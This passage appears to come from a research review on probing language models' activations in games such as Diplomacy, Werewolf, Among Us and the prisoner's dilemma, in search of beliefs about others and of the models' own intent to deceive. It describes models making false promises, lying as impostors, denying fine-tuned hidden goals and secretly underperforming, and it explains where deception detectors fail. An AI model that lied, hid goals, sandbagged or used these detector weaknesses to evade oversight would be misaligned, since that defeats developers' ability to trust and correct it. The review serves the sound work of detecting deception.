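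These features describe how Gemma represents Qwen's text, so they can't show what Qwen represented when writing it. One hypothesis from the analysis was that Qwen proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. Language-model judges given this hypothesis were 27 percentage points better at telling early from late play, but the result was not statistically significant. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model's internals largely untested.

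### An experiment on broken promises

Researchers have trained activation probes for broken promises in simpler games. In Diplomacy, an open-weight language model could play France while other models play the remaining powers. The experiment would test whether the model playing France represents Germany's promise to stay out of Burgundy as false.

The labels should separate lies from changes of mind. The researcher can make 50 copies of the game just before Germany sends its promise and have Germany submit its orders immediately in each one. The share of copies in which Germany invades estimates what it planned at that moment. Repeating this at the end of the talks gives a second estimate.

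| Chance of invasion when promising | Chance of invasion after the talks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Sincere promise |
| Low | High | Change of mind |
| High | High | False promise |
| High | Low | False promise, later abandoned plan |

A false promise may be an attempt to deceive France, or just a polite phrase that the model doesn't take into account when it later picks its moves. The test by Ward and colleagues can help distinguish the two. The researcher replays the moment but guarantees to Germany that France's army will leave Burgundy whatever Germany writes. If Germany then stops making the promise, the promise was probably meant to get the army to leave.

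The best time to probe France is at the last word of Germany's message, before France starts its reply. The label should be what Germany planned when it made the promise, because France can't be expected to foresee a change of mind caused by a later conversation. The researcher should also probe France just before the message arrives. If the earlier probe works equally well, it has detected a dangerous border rather than anything about the promise.

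The probe should also beat a predictor that receives the board, the conversation, Germany's record of broken promises and the bait, switch and edge scores. For a second comparison, researchers could train the same kind of probe on a model, such as Gemma, that reads France's side of the game without playing. If that probe does as well, France's representation may come from ordinary language training rather than from playing. The test games should include models that never played Germany in the probe's training data, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a habitual liar's style.

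As in Kuhn poker, the probe may instead detect the network's own plan, which here is to defend Burgundy. The researcher can check this in positions where France has no unit near enough to defend Burgundy and would give the same orders whether or not it believed Germany.

For the intervention, the researcher would average France's activations separately for false and sincere promises, using positions matched for how tempting an invasion is, and subtract the sincere average from the false one, as Karvonen did for chess skill. Adding this difference while France reads a sincere promise from Germany should make France more likely to defend Burgundy. It should not change France's orders on the Italian border if Italy made a promise in the same turn, and it should have no effect where no German unit can reach Burgundy. A random vector of the same length would again serve as a control.

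If France becomes more defensive on every border, the direction represents general distrust or danger. If France instead begins to break its own promises, the direction more likely represents betrayal in general, regardless of who commits it, and a probe along it would not show whether the network was predicting another player's lie or was about to lie itself.

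## Language models' beliefs about other players

If a language model playing France represents Germany's promise as false, it may have learned to do so from ordinary text, which contains many examples of deception. Most research on what language models represent about other minds uses false-belief stories, such as the Sally-Anne test, in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue. These stories have produced stronger causal evidence than conversational games have so far, but they are only a few sentences long, and the model's answer has no consequences.

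### Decoding and steering a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B a set of stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement, in this case about the milk, and trained linear probes on every attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether the protagonist believed it.

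Linear probes could predict the first label from many heads. For the second label, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Like the colour of a disc in Othello, Noor's belief depends on a combination of two facts, here whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. The probes could predict her belief only because the network had already combined these facts.

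Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads in the direction for false statements that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Steering in random directions changed almost nothing. Steering in the false-belief direction also raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 40% when it predicted what a mistaken character would do.

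Pushing a model towards the out-of-date answer would also raise its accuracy on false beliefs but lower it on true ones, so the best measure is how often the model gets both versions of a story right. In Mistral this rose from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek-7B it rose only from 37% to 38%, although false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, so steering that model may have done little more than favour one kind of answer. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies similar probes and interventions to models that also process images.

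### Looking up a belief when it is needed

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama-3-70B answers questions about what a character believes. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in order of appearance, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the second drink. To answer, it uses those marks to identify the second drink, then looks back at that drink to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

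Their main evidence is a patching experiment. They wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. When they copied the activations at the last token from this story into the original one after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 test cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 instead changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, as they had predicted. Beer is the wrong answer in the original story and doesn't appear in the second, so those layers must hold something like "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

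If the text says that one character can see the other, a further lookback brings information about the observed character to the observer. The experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so it explains how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used even simpler texts, in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. In three model families, the directions that control the believed colour also control the real one, about 90% as strongly. Other directions, at the end of the question, select which colour the model reports. Replacing these with directions from a text about another object always switched the answer between the cup's believed and real colours, and never produced the other object's colour. Removing the selecting directions from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy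 on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

A probe on the colour word could perfectly distinguish believed colours from real ones, even though the directions that control the answer at that word don't distinguish them. The results of probing can therefore depend on where a researcher probes as well as what they probe for. These models seem to look up a belief when a question requires it, so a probe in the middle of a game may not detect another player's belief until the network makes a decision that depends on it. Asking the network what player 2 believes may also produce a representation that it would never have formed while playing.

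### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

The mechanism may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) includes a set of stories in which Alice drives past a food truck that then moves to another street, so her belief about its location becomes out of date. A photograph taken before the move becomes out of date in the same way, as does a copy of a list in the programming language Python when the original changes. After `b = a.copy()`, changing `a` leaves `b` as it was, whereas after `b = a`, changing `a` also changes `b`.

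In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of attention heads responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. Sahin and colleagues added the average difference between out-of-date and current cases to 22 heads in the first group. On belief questions, the difference from belief stories shifted the log odds between the two answers by 20.9 more than a random direction did. The difference from photographs shifted them by 23.2, and the difference from code by 15.6.

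The reverse transfer was weaker. The belief direction had 68% of the photograph direction's effect on questions about photographs, and 36% of the code direction's effect on code. Other parts of the model may still be specific to beliefs, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. But a direction that seems to represent "player 2 is mistaken" may instead represent "this record is out of date". A researcher can check for this by adding an out-of-date notice board to the game.

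### Asking players what they believe

In Werewolf and Mafia, a small group of players know one another's secret roles and the rest have to work out who they are. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote to expel someone. In many versions, a villager called the seer can check one player's role each night. The game log records every role, so a researcher can check at any point whether a belief about a player's role is correct. Players also have to revise their beliefs as the conversation continues, and those beliefs lead to the votes that decide the game.

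Studies of these games in 2026 have mostly asked models what they believe, without examining their activations. But a model may state one belief and act on another. Sobotka and colleagues did both, asking models about the same hidden variables that their linear probes predicted, in the same context.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 versions of open-weight models on 1,224 messages in which one Werewolf player voices suspicion of another. The model took the position of a villager and rated both players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), then read the message and reported how much its beliefs had changed. Before reading the message, models of up to 4 billion parameters rated real werewolves 0.80 higher than real villagers, and models above 10 billion rated them about 1.3 higher.

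When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. This similarity is weak evidence against the models, because an observer who trusts two accusers equally has little reason to treat their accusations differently. The results for distrusted accusers are more informative. When a distrusted werewolf made the accusation, suspicion of the target rose by 0.30 in the smallest models but fell by 0.12 in models with 30 billion parameters or more. The models received their earlier ratings along with the message, which may have anchored their answers.

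*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) questions every living player after each public message, using a copy of the player's conversation so that neither the question nor the answer becomes part of the game. In 30 games between DeepSeek agents, non-Mafia agents voted for the player they had just ranked as most suspicious 176 out of 204 times (86%), compared with 23.5% for random voting. The agents were also overconfident. When they gave a role with at least 80% confidence, they were right 61% of the time.

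The agents predicted that another player suspected them in 1,105 of 5,301 comparisons, but the other player reported suspecting them in only 420. Researchers training a probe for "player 2 suspects me" therefore have to choose a label. Using player 2's own report tests whether the network tracks player 2, while using the network's prediction tests what the network itself represents, including its mistakes. Both labels are noisy: when Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and at night. Averaging several answers would give a better label.

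### Beliefs that don't match actions or results

A close match between reports and votes does not show that the belief caused the vote, and other studies find much weaker links. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Werewolf agents role probabilities that a separate program calculated from the game's events. The villagers' side won 39% of 200 games with this help, compared with 20.5% of matched games without it. Yet the agents' actions agreed with those probabilities only about 21% of the time, and giving the probabilities only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers. Gao and colleagues leave the cause unresolved. Their program would make a strong input-only baseline for a probe.

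Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, measured how accurate a language model's beliefs were when it captured pieces in his variant of chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's secret royal piece, and each side can secretly transfer royal status to another piece during the game. Each turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a move and its probabilities for where the royal piece was. It had put more than 50% on the piece it took in 62 captures, and was right in one of them. Across all its captures, the average squared error of its probabilities was 0.14, seven times the 0.02 it would have scored by treating every enemy piece as equally likely.

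Selection explains part of this, since a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one. The model also gave its belief and its move in the same response, so it may have chosen a capture first and then stated a belief to match. With an open-weight model, a researcher could probe for the royal piece's location before the model writes anything. If the probe were much more accurate than the stated probabilities, the model would have had information that its answer did not reflect.

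Game results can also misrepresent a model's skills. In Among Us, impostors secretly kill crewmates, and the players hold meetings to vote out suspects. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) built a benchmark called AmongUs-X from this game, ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models, and asked the agents for their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting. A model's rating as a crewmate, calculated from wins, correlated at 0.81 with its skill at detecting impostors. Its rating as an impostor correlated at only 0.22 with how well it deceived the others and 0.47 with how well it survived. When models played copies of themselves, they all scored below zero on successful deception.

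With only about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from −0.25 to 0.6, so the rating may still reflect some deception. But an impostor can clearly win without deceiving anyone, so a researcher who wants examples of successful lies should select them by how the listeners' beliefs changed rather than by who won.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes the largest collection of games, which comes from a 2025 competition. It has 29,571 games, 6,214 of them Secret Mafia, with each player's observations and actions at every turn. A researcher could feed one player's observations to an open-weight model and probe for the other players' roles. The competition's rankings are less useful, because in Secret Mafia they partly reflect which agents survived their opponents' invalid moves.

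The table shows how these logs could label a probe.

| Log | Hidden fact | Belief | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Roles of accuser and target | Observer's ratings before and after one message | The second answer may depend on the first |
| Karpov and colleagues | Every player's role | Every living player's report after each message | Repeated answers often disagree |
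| Joshi | Location of the royal piece | Model's probabilities each turn | Pieces that are easy to capture are rarely royal |
| Mirakhor | Who the impostors are | Reports at fixed points in meetings | Winning is a poor sign of deception |
| *MINDGAMES* | Every player's role | A researcher must ask for it in a replay | Invalid moves affect the results |

### Player 3's role and player 2's belief about it

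A network's belief that player 3 is a werewolf is first-order. Its belief that player 2 thinks so is second-order, because it is a belief about a belief. (Researchers who use false-belief stories call a question about a character's belief first-order, because they don't count the reader's own belief.) The network's first- and second-order beliefs are easy to confuse because they have the same label whenever player 2 is right. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports a similar problem in existing tests, where many questions about nested beliefs require fewer levels of reasoning than their wording suggests. When models get such questions wrong, they often retrieve evidence for a shallower chain of beliefs.

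One can separate the two with a game in which the network plays the seer and has privately checked player 3. During the day, player 4 accuses player 3 of being a werewolf. Player 2 is a program that believes any accusation it hears, but it leaves the room for a while, either before the accusation, so that it misses it, or afterward. There are four possible states, because player 3 may or may not be a werewolf and player 2 may or may not have heard the accusation.

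| Seer's check of player 3 | Player 2 leaves | Is player 3 a werewolf? | Does player 2 believe so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | After the accusation | Yes | Yes |
| Werewolf | Before the accusation | Yes | No |
| Villager | After the accusation | No | Yes |
| Villager | Before the accusation | No | No |

The middle two rows matter most. In one, player 3 is a werewolf and player 2 doesn't suspect it. In the other, player 3 is innocent but player 2 is convinced that player 3 is a werewolf. In both rows, a probe for player 3's role and a probe for player 2's belief should give opposite answers. If the role and belief labels agree in 90% of ordinary games, a probe that detects only player 3's role will score 90% on player 2's belief. It will score 50% if the four states appear in equal numbers.

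The words for player 2's departure are the same in every state and only their order changes, so counting words can't reveal the belief. A simple predictor could still learn the order of two events, so other players should also come and go at different times. The best time to probe is just before the network predicts player 2's vote or decides whom to persuade. Like the photograph, a notice board that someone copied before or after the accusation would test whether the probe responds only to players.

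### Players who only look suspicious

A probe that seems to detect werewolves may only detect the player whom others accused most. Votes can mislead in the same way. In *SocialGym* (2026), village-side players run by GPT-5-mini voted for a werewolf 77% of the time, compared with 39% for random votes. They might have achieved much of that gain by counting accusations, and the 77% includes votes by the seer, who may already know a werewolf's identity.

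*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes suspicious behavior a less reliable sign of guilt by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote them out and therefore tries to look guilty. Villagers played by GPT-4.1 won all 11 games without the Jester but only 35% of games with one. Mittal attributes the drop to a failure to reason about the Jester's incentives. Some of it must come from the rules, since even careful villagers would sometimes lose to the added third side. The original game was evidently easy to win by voting out whoever looked most suspicious.

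The equivalent control for a probe compares werewolves with Jesters and innocent villagers who have received the same number of accusations. A probe that only counts accusations will have an AUC of 0.5. The network must also have evidence that distinguishes these players, or even a perfect observer could not tell them apart. The seer's private check provides this evidence, and player 3 receives exactly one accusation in each of the four states above. In ordinary games, the input-only baseline should receive the full record of accusations, votes and claimed roles.

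An intervention can then test whether the network uses the two beliefs separately. When the seer knows that player 3 is innocent and player 2 has not heard the accusation, a researcher could add the direction for "player 2 believes player 3 is a werewolf". The network should then predict that player 2 will vote against player 3, and it may defend player 3, but it should not vote against player 3 itself. If it does, the direction has changed the network's own belief about player 3, or perhaps only how suspicious player 3 looks.

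## Language models' own intent to deceive, inside and outside games

A language model that plays a villager in Werewolf has to work out who is lying. When it plays a werewolf, it has a reason to lie, and a researcher can look for signs of the lie in its activations. AI safety researchers hope that methods like this will also catch a model that deceives its users or developers.

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples of deception that they can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. They care most about strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect fools predators without attempting anything. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may simply have learned that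 whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the bluff depends on a belief about how the opponent will react. To distinguish the poker player from the dog, a researcher can change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. A network that bluffs at the same equilibrium rate against every opponent would look more like the dog.

### Impostors in Among Us

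Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of *Among Us* with five crewmates and two impostors. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates to outnumber them, or by lasting until the 50-step limit. Each model received the rules, its role and what it had observed, but no examples of how to deceive. In one game, a Llama 3.3 impostor wrote in its private reasoning that it could direct suspicion at others by commenting on their movements. It then told the meeting that one player had gone to Weapons and seemed to disappear.

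That remark may well have been true. The researchers call a statement a lie only if it is intentionally false, but they call it deceptive if it is meant to mislead for advantage, even if it is true. GPT-4o-mini scored every output from 1 to 10 for both lying and deception, and the researchers converted the scores into yes-or-no labels.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained their main probe outside the game, on responses to instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The probe used activations from the middle layer of Phi-4, a 40-layer model. They then tested it on text from the game. The table shows its AUC for detecting deception when Phi-4 received only the player's output, and when it also received more of the original context.

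| Text given to Phi-4 | Speech | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Player's output alone | 0.984 | 0.653 |
| With the player's private reasoning | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| With the game record as well | 0.967 | 0.938 |
| With the prompt that names the role as well | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence, because the probe may simply detect the prompt's statement that the model is an impostor. The low score for actions alone is unsurprising, because about 77% of the actions are not speech, and an impostor who walks to Storage produces the same text as a crewmate who does.

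The 0.984 for speech is weaker evidence about intent than it looks. Phi-4 received neither the role nor the reasoning, so its activations can contain the speaker's plan only as far as the statement reveals it. It read a single line from the meeting as an outsider would, much like the Gemma model that read another model's Diplomacy records. The result therefore shows that impostors' statements differ from crewmates' statements, and that a probe trained on pretended dishonesty detects the difference. A simple text classifier might do as well, but the main results don't include one.

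The labels are a further problem, because they mostly follow the role. Crewmates almost never lie, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the deception label correlates strongly with being an impostor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impostors make 200 statements, 180 of them deceptive, and crewmates make 500, 5 of them deceptive. A probe that detects only the role would flag 180 of the 185 deceptive statements and 20 of the 515 others. Its AUC would be

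(180/185 + 495/515) / 2 = 0.97.

A probe could thus score almost perfectly without distinguishing an impostor's lie from an impostor's honest remark. This matters because impostors often avoid lying. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and seldom lied outright. They became more evasive under suspicion, although this rarely helped them win.

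### Features labelled "deception"

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.3 70B distinguished impostors from crewmates. They chose ten features that differed between honest and dishonest answers to ordinary questions. A feature labelled as promoting honesty had an AUC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception had an AUC of 0.851. Five others were at or near chance.

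The two successful features gave no control over lying. When the researchers steered Llama with them, small changes left the impostors playing as before, and larger ones made them hallucinate. The researchers give examples of this but don't report how often the impostors lied before and after steering. The features may respond to the impostor role or to the way impostors talk, in which case changing them would not remove the reason to lie. Llama may also have other ways to produce the same lie, just as a network can keep spare copies of a variable after a researcher deletes one direction that represents it.

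*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in a test that adapts the party game Secret Hitler to a single decision. The model receives an invented record of earlier rounds in which it is the secret leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. A law in the game forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

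Lying at least once is a low bar, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies one time in ten has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. However, the lies are unusually easy to label, because the model is told its faction and has to answer a direct question about it.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined features that already had automatic labels. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a secrecy feature was reliably active. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model still claimed to belong to the wrong faction. Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could at least control a topic.

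A feature labelled "deception" may respond to text about deception, so it may not activate when a model lies about another topic, such as by falsely answering "I am a Liberal". In Among Us, a feature labelled as responding to contexts involving deception had an AUC of 0.182, meaning it was usually more active for crewmates. This fits the explanation, because crewmates spend meetings discussing who might be lying.

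The models may still represent their own lies, even though the features were inactive. In chess, sparse autoencoders captured forks poorly, while a linear probe detected them much better. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and report that unlabelled features did separate responses in a different test, about insider trading. One model's most distinctive features in that test concerned securities regulation and the code for executing trades. These features may have separated responses in which the model traded from those in which it refused, whether or not anyone was deceived.

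### False promises in the prisoner's dilemma

Promises allow a cleaner comparison than roles, because the same player can keep one promise and break the next. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had copies of Gemma 3 12B play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. After choosing a move, each player sent the other a non-binding message. The game reversed 10% of moves at random, so a player who defected could always blame a random reversal.

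Each player had a private persona. Neutral players tried to maximise their payoff, benevolent players avoided exploiting others, and deceptive players had instructions to mislead their opponent for their own benefit. Deceptive players broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral players and none for benevolent ones.

The main test used only deceptive players, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the persona. It covered 1,261 rounds in which the player had promised to cooperate but the final move was to defect. In 25 of these, the player had chosen to cooperate and the game reversed its move, while in the rest the player had chosen to defect. A linear probe two-thirds of the way through the network separated the two kinds of round perfectly.

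| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations as the player declares its move | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as past moves | 0.76 |
| Text of the message | 0.65 |
| Words in the private reasoning | 0.50 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the activations encode deceptive intent. Their input-only baselines are a strength of the study. However, the paper lists the player's "decided action" among the facts from the prompt, which is puzzling because a classifier given the chosen move would also have scored 1.00. The baseline classifier presumably received the move after any reversal, which was the same in every round of this test.

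There were only 25 sincere promises, so each test set in the five-fold cross-validation contained about five. The 95% interval for the message classifier runs from 0.51 to 0.77, and the probe scored 0.39 on shuffled labels, which is below chance. The researchers correctly point out that class imbalance does not bias the AUC, but the estimate still depends on those 25 promises.

The test could probably have used ten times as many rounds. If the game reverses 10% of moves, 25 reversals imply about 250 rounds in which a deceptive player promised to cooperate and chose to do so. The test left out the 225 or so in which the move went through, to keep the final move the same. Leaving them out was unnecessary, because the reversal happened after the network had computed the activations and could not have affected them.

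The probe used activations from the moment the player declared its move, which creates a problem that more data would not solve. A network about to output "defect" must contain information that leads to that word, whether or not it has made a promise, so a probe that detects the choice of move should reach an AUC of 1.00. As with Cicero's broken promises, the player might have been sincere when it made the promise and changed its mind later.

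A better place to probe is the last word of the promise, before the player starts its next move. Running copies of the game from that point, as in the proposed Diplomacy experiment, would show how often the player defects if it moves immediately, and therefore whether the promise was probably false when it was written. The researcher should compare promises with nearly identical wording. The baseline should also get the full history of moves, since a player may be more likely to retaliate if another player has just defected against it.

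Games without messages would provide a control. If the probe's direction also predicts defection when the player has promised nothing, it represents a plan to defect. A plan to deceive should also include the aim of making the opponent expect cooperation. The test by Ward and colleagues can check for that aim, since a player that makes false promises to secure cooperation should make fewer of them when the opponent is certain to cooperate anyway.

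Steering could separate the two plans in the same way. Subtracting the direction while the player writes a false promise should make the player keep the promise or admit that it plans to defect. Subtracting it in games without messages should have little effect on the player's moves. If the subtraction makes the player cooperate just as much in those games, the direction controls cooperation in general.

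### Lies that come from training

The Among Us probe was trained on pretended dishonesty and worked in a game. A game is useful as a testbed only if a detector developed in it also works outside it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report testing probes trained on their game data on three other datasets. The probes worked on the two that involve instructions to be dishonest but failed on TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with correct and incorrect answers and has no such instruction. This failure is hard to interpret because TruthfulQA's incorrect answers need not be lies by the model that processes them. The successes show only that the probes transfer from one kind of assigned dishonesty to another.

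Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set a harder test in *Did you lie?* by fine-tuning 13 models to have a secret behaviour and deny it. One model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. When asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender, even though it states in its private reasoning that the user is female.

The detectors that did not read this reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on base models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is guessing. On the fine-tuned models, two of these detectors fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the best fell to 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. They note that some circularity of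 this kind is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes what it denies is itself a form of lie detection.

The result is a warning for anyone who develops a detector on instructed lies, and many lies in games come from an assigned role. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) revisited the result with new probes and a much larger training dataset, called FIBS. About an eighth of the dataset's 163,016 transcripts come from three games: Among Us, Werewolf and a negotiation between a buyer and a seller.

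They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, instead of trying to establish intent. They count a model as believing something if the preceding text gives clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once they remove a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. The FIBS labels rely on evidence in the text, which suits games because the prompt contains the player's role and what the player has seen.

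This definition leaves out much of the deception in games. A poker bet is not a statement, so a bluff is not a knowing falsehood. An impostor's vague answer is not one either. The definition can also count an honest mistake as a lie, because it relies on the evidence in the prompt. For example, a model playing Kuhn poker might misread its 1 as a 3 and sincerely announce that it holds the 3, even though the prompt clearly showed a 1.

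Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the main problem with the Among Us labels by separating the speaker's role from whether the statement is true. Their data have 1,616 statements in each of four groups: true and false statements by crewmates, and true and false statements by impostors. A probe that detects only the role would classify half the statements correctly as true or false. Their Werewolf data have the same design, with 1,673 statements in each group.

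Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all of the crewmates' lies by replaying a moment of the game with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood, then deleting the instruction from the record. Statements produced this way could be worded detectably differently from the others. In Werewolf, all of them are lies by players on the villagers' side, so a probe that detected only these statements would classify 75% of the data correctly. Such a probe would classify 55% of the Among Us data correctly, because most of the impostors' true statements also came from instructions.

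The negotiation data partly avoid both problems. The seller knows the true condition of an item, such as a laptop that often runs hot, and the buyer does not. Neither role requires lying, and none of the statements were made under an added instruction to lie. But sellers made 77% of the false statements, so guessing that every seller lies and every buyer tells the truth would be right 67% of the time. A baseline therefore needs to include the speaker's role here too.

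Hollinsworth and colleagues do not appear to have trained a probe on the games alone, or on everything except the games. In their closest experiment, described in an appendix, they varied how many of the 28 data sources the training set included, but they chose the sources at random and reported averages. With about 39,000 training examples, using all 28 sources instead of 14 changed the AUC by at most 0.005 on a test of agents with a secret side task. This suggests that most sources are replaceable, but not that games alone would be enough.

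The researchers tested the probes on hidden goals using seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. They asked each model about its own secret, which it falsely denied, and about the other models' secrets, which it could honestly deny. They then removed the private reasoning, asked whether the model had responded truthfully, and probed its activations. The AUC of their most flexible probe ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across the eight models, with a median of 0.91.

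This is much better than the earlier results, but a simple baseline had the same median AUC of 0.91. The baseline compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as answers to the question about truthfulness. When each method flagged no more than 2% of honest answers, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the baseline 39%. For the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, the baseline was clearly better, at 0.97 and 0.96 compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the probe. Both methods use information that the visible denial does not contain, but on these models the probe added little to what the researchers could learn from the model's own probabilities.

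Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe directly with the best one from the earlier study, this time leaving the private reasoning in the context. Their probe had a median AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the earlier one. Simpler linear probes trained on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the design of the probe. The two studies also differed in their questions, base models and training data, and nobody has measured how much each contributed, so we don't know how much the games helped, if at all.

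Since FIBS is public, the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could train one probe on the 20,000 game transcripts, another on 20,000 from other sources, and a third on an equal mixture, then test all three on the models with hidden goals. If the game probe did as well as the others, that would be the first good evidence that games can stand in for other settings. The game probe should also beat the model's own probabilities, since otherwise there would be little reason to use a probe.

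### Lying with permission

The most common objection to using games to study deception is that games allow lying. Among Us requires impostors to mislead the other players, and everyone playing knows this, so a model that does it well is following instructions. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is just continuing a piece of fiction. If the two differ internally, a detector trained on games may flag a model that is playing a role and miss one that is really lying to its user.

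Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reply that the game is a reasonable proxy for situations in which deception helps an agent achieve its goals, and that it measures how well a model can deceive rather than how willing it is to deceive. This is a fair answer for a study of ability, but a detector requires permitted and forbidden lies to share some computation.

A language model may represent some of the same things when it lies in a game as when it lies outside one. An impostor in Among Us who falsely claims to have been in Electrical has to keep track of where it really was, what the other players saw and which story they would accept. A coding assistant that hides a failed test from its user has to keep track of the failure, what the user has seen and which report the user would believe. Both have to do this whether or not the lie is allowed. A probe for "my statement contradicts what I know"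 could therefore work in both settings, even if a probe for "I am playing a deceiver" could not.

The evidence so far is mixed. The drop that Cooney and colleagues found suggests that detectors often rely on features of instructed lying. But Hollinsworth and colleagues later found that probes trained mostly on conversations with artificial lies could detect many denials of hidden goals, which suggests that the drop was not inevitable. Neither study varied whether the model had permission to deceive while keeping everything else the same.

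A researcher could run the negotiation game in two versions, with the same laptop, prices and buyer's questions but different rules. In one version, the rules would state that both sides may bluff about anything. In the other, they would state that false claims about an item's condition are fraud. The researcher would collect true and false answers about overheating in both versions, train a probe on the version that permits lying and test it on the one that forbids it.

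If the probe works equally well on forbidden lies, permission makes little difference to whatever it detects. If it fails, the next step is to train a new probe on the forbidden lies. If the new probe succeeds, that would show that the models represent permitted and forbidden lies differently. If it also fails, that would suggest that forbidden lies are harder to detect. The experiment needs models that lie when the rules forbid it. Secret Agenda suggests that these are easy to find, since its models lied despite a law against lying.

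Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can also change what a model believes, so a false answer in either version might be sincere. To check, the researcher could copy the game just before the seller answers and, in the copy, have an inspector with no influence on the sale ask the seller about the laptop. Sellers who tell the inspector about the overheating but deny it to the buyer are good examples of lying.

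Even if a detector's output doesn't depend on whether deception is permitted, it may depend on which character the model is playing. The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves like the original model for users on the free tier. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the free-tier character may not "believe" it has the goal.

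Another of their models secretly underperforms on mathematics questions in English. The probe detected its denials with an AUC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. A detector may therefore need the relevant belief to be active when the model lies. Games make this easy because the prompt restates an impostor's role on every turn. A model that lies to its user may get no such reminder, so success in a game could overstate how well a detector would work elsewhere.

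### A checklist for game testbeds

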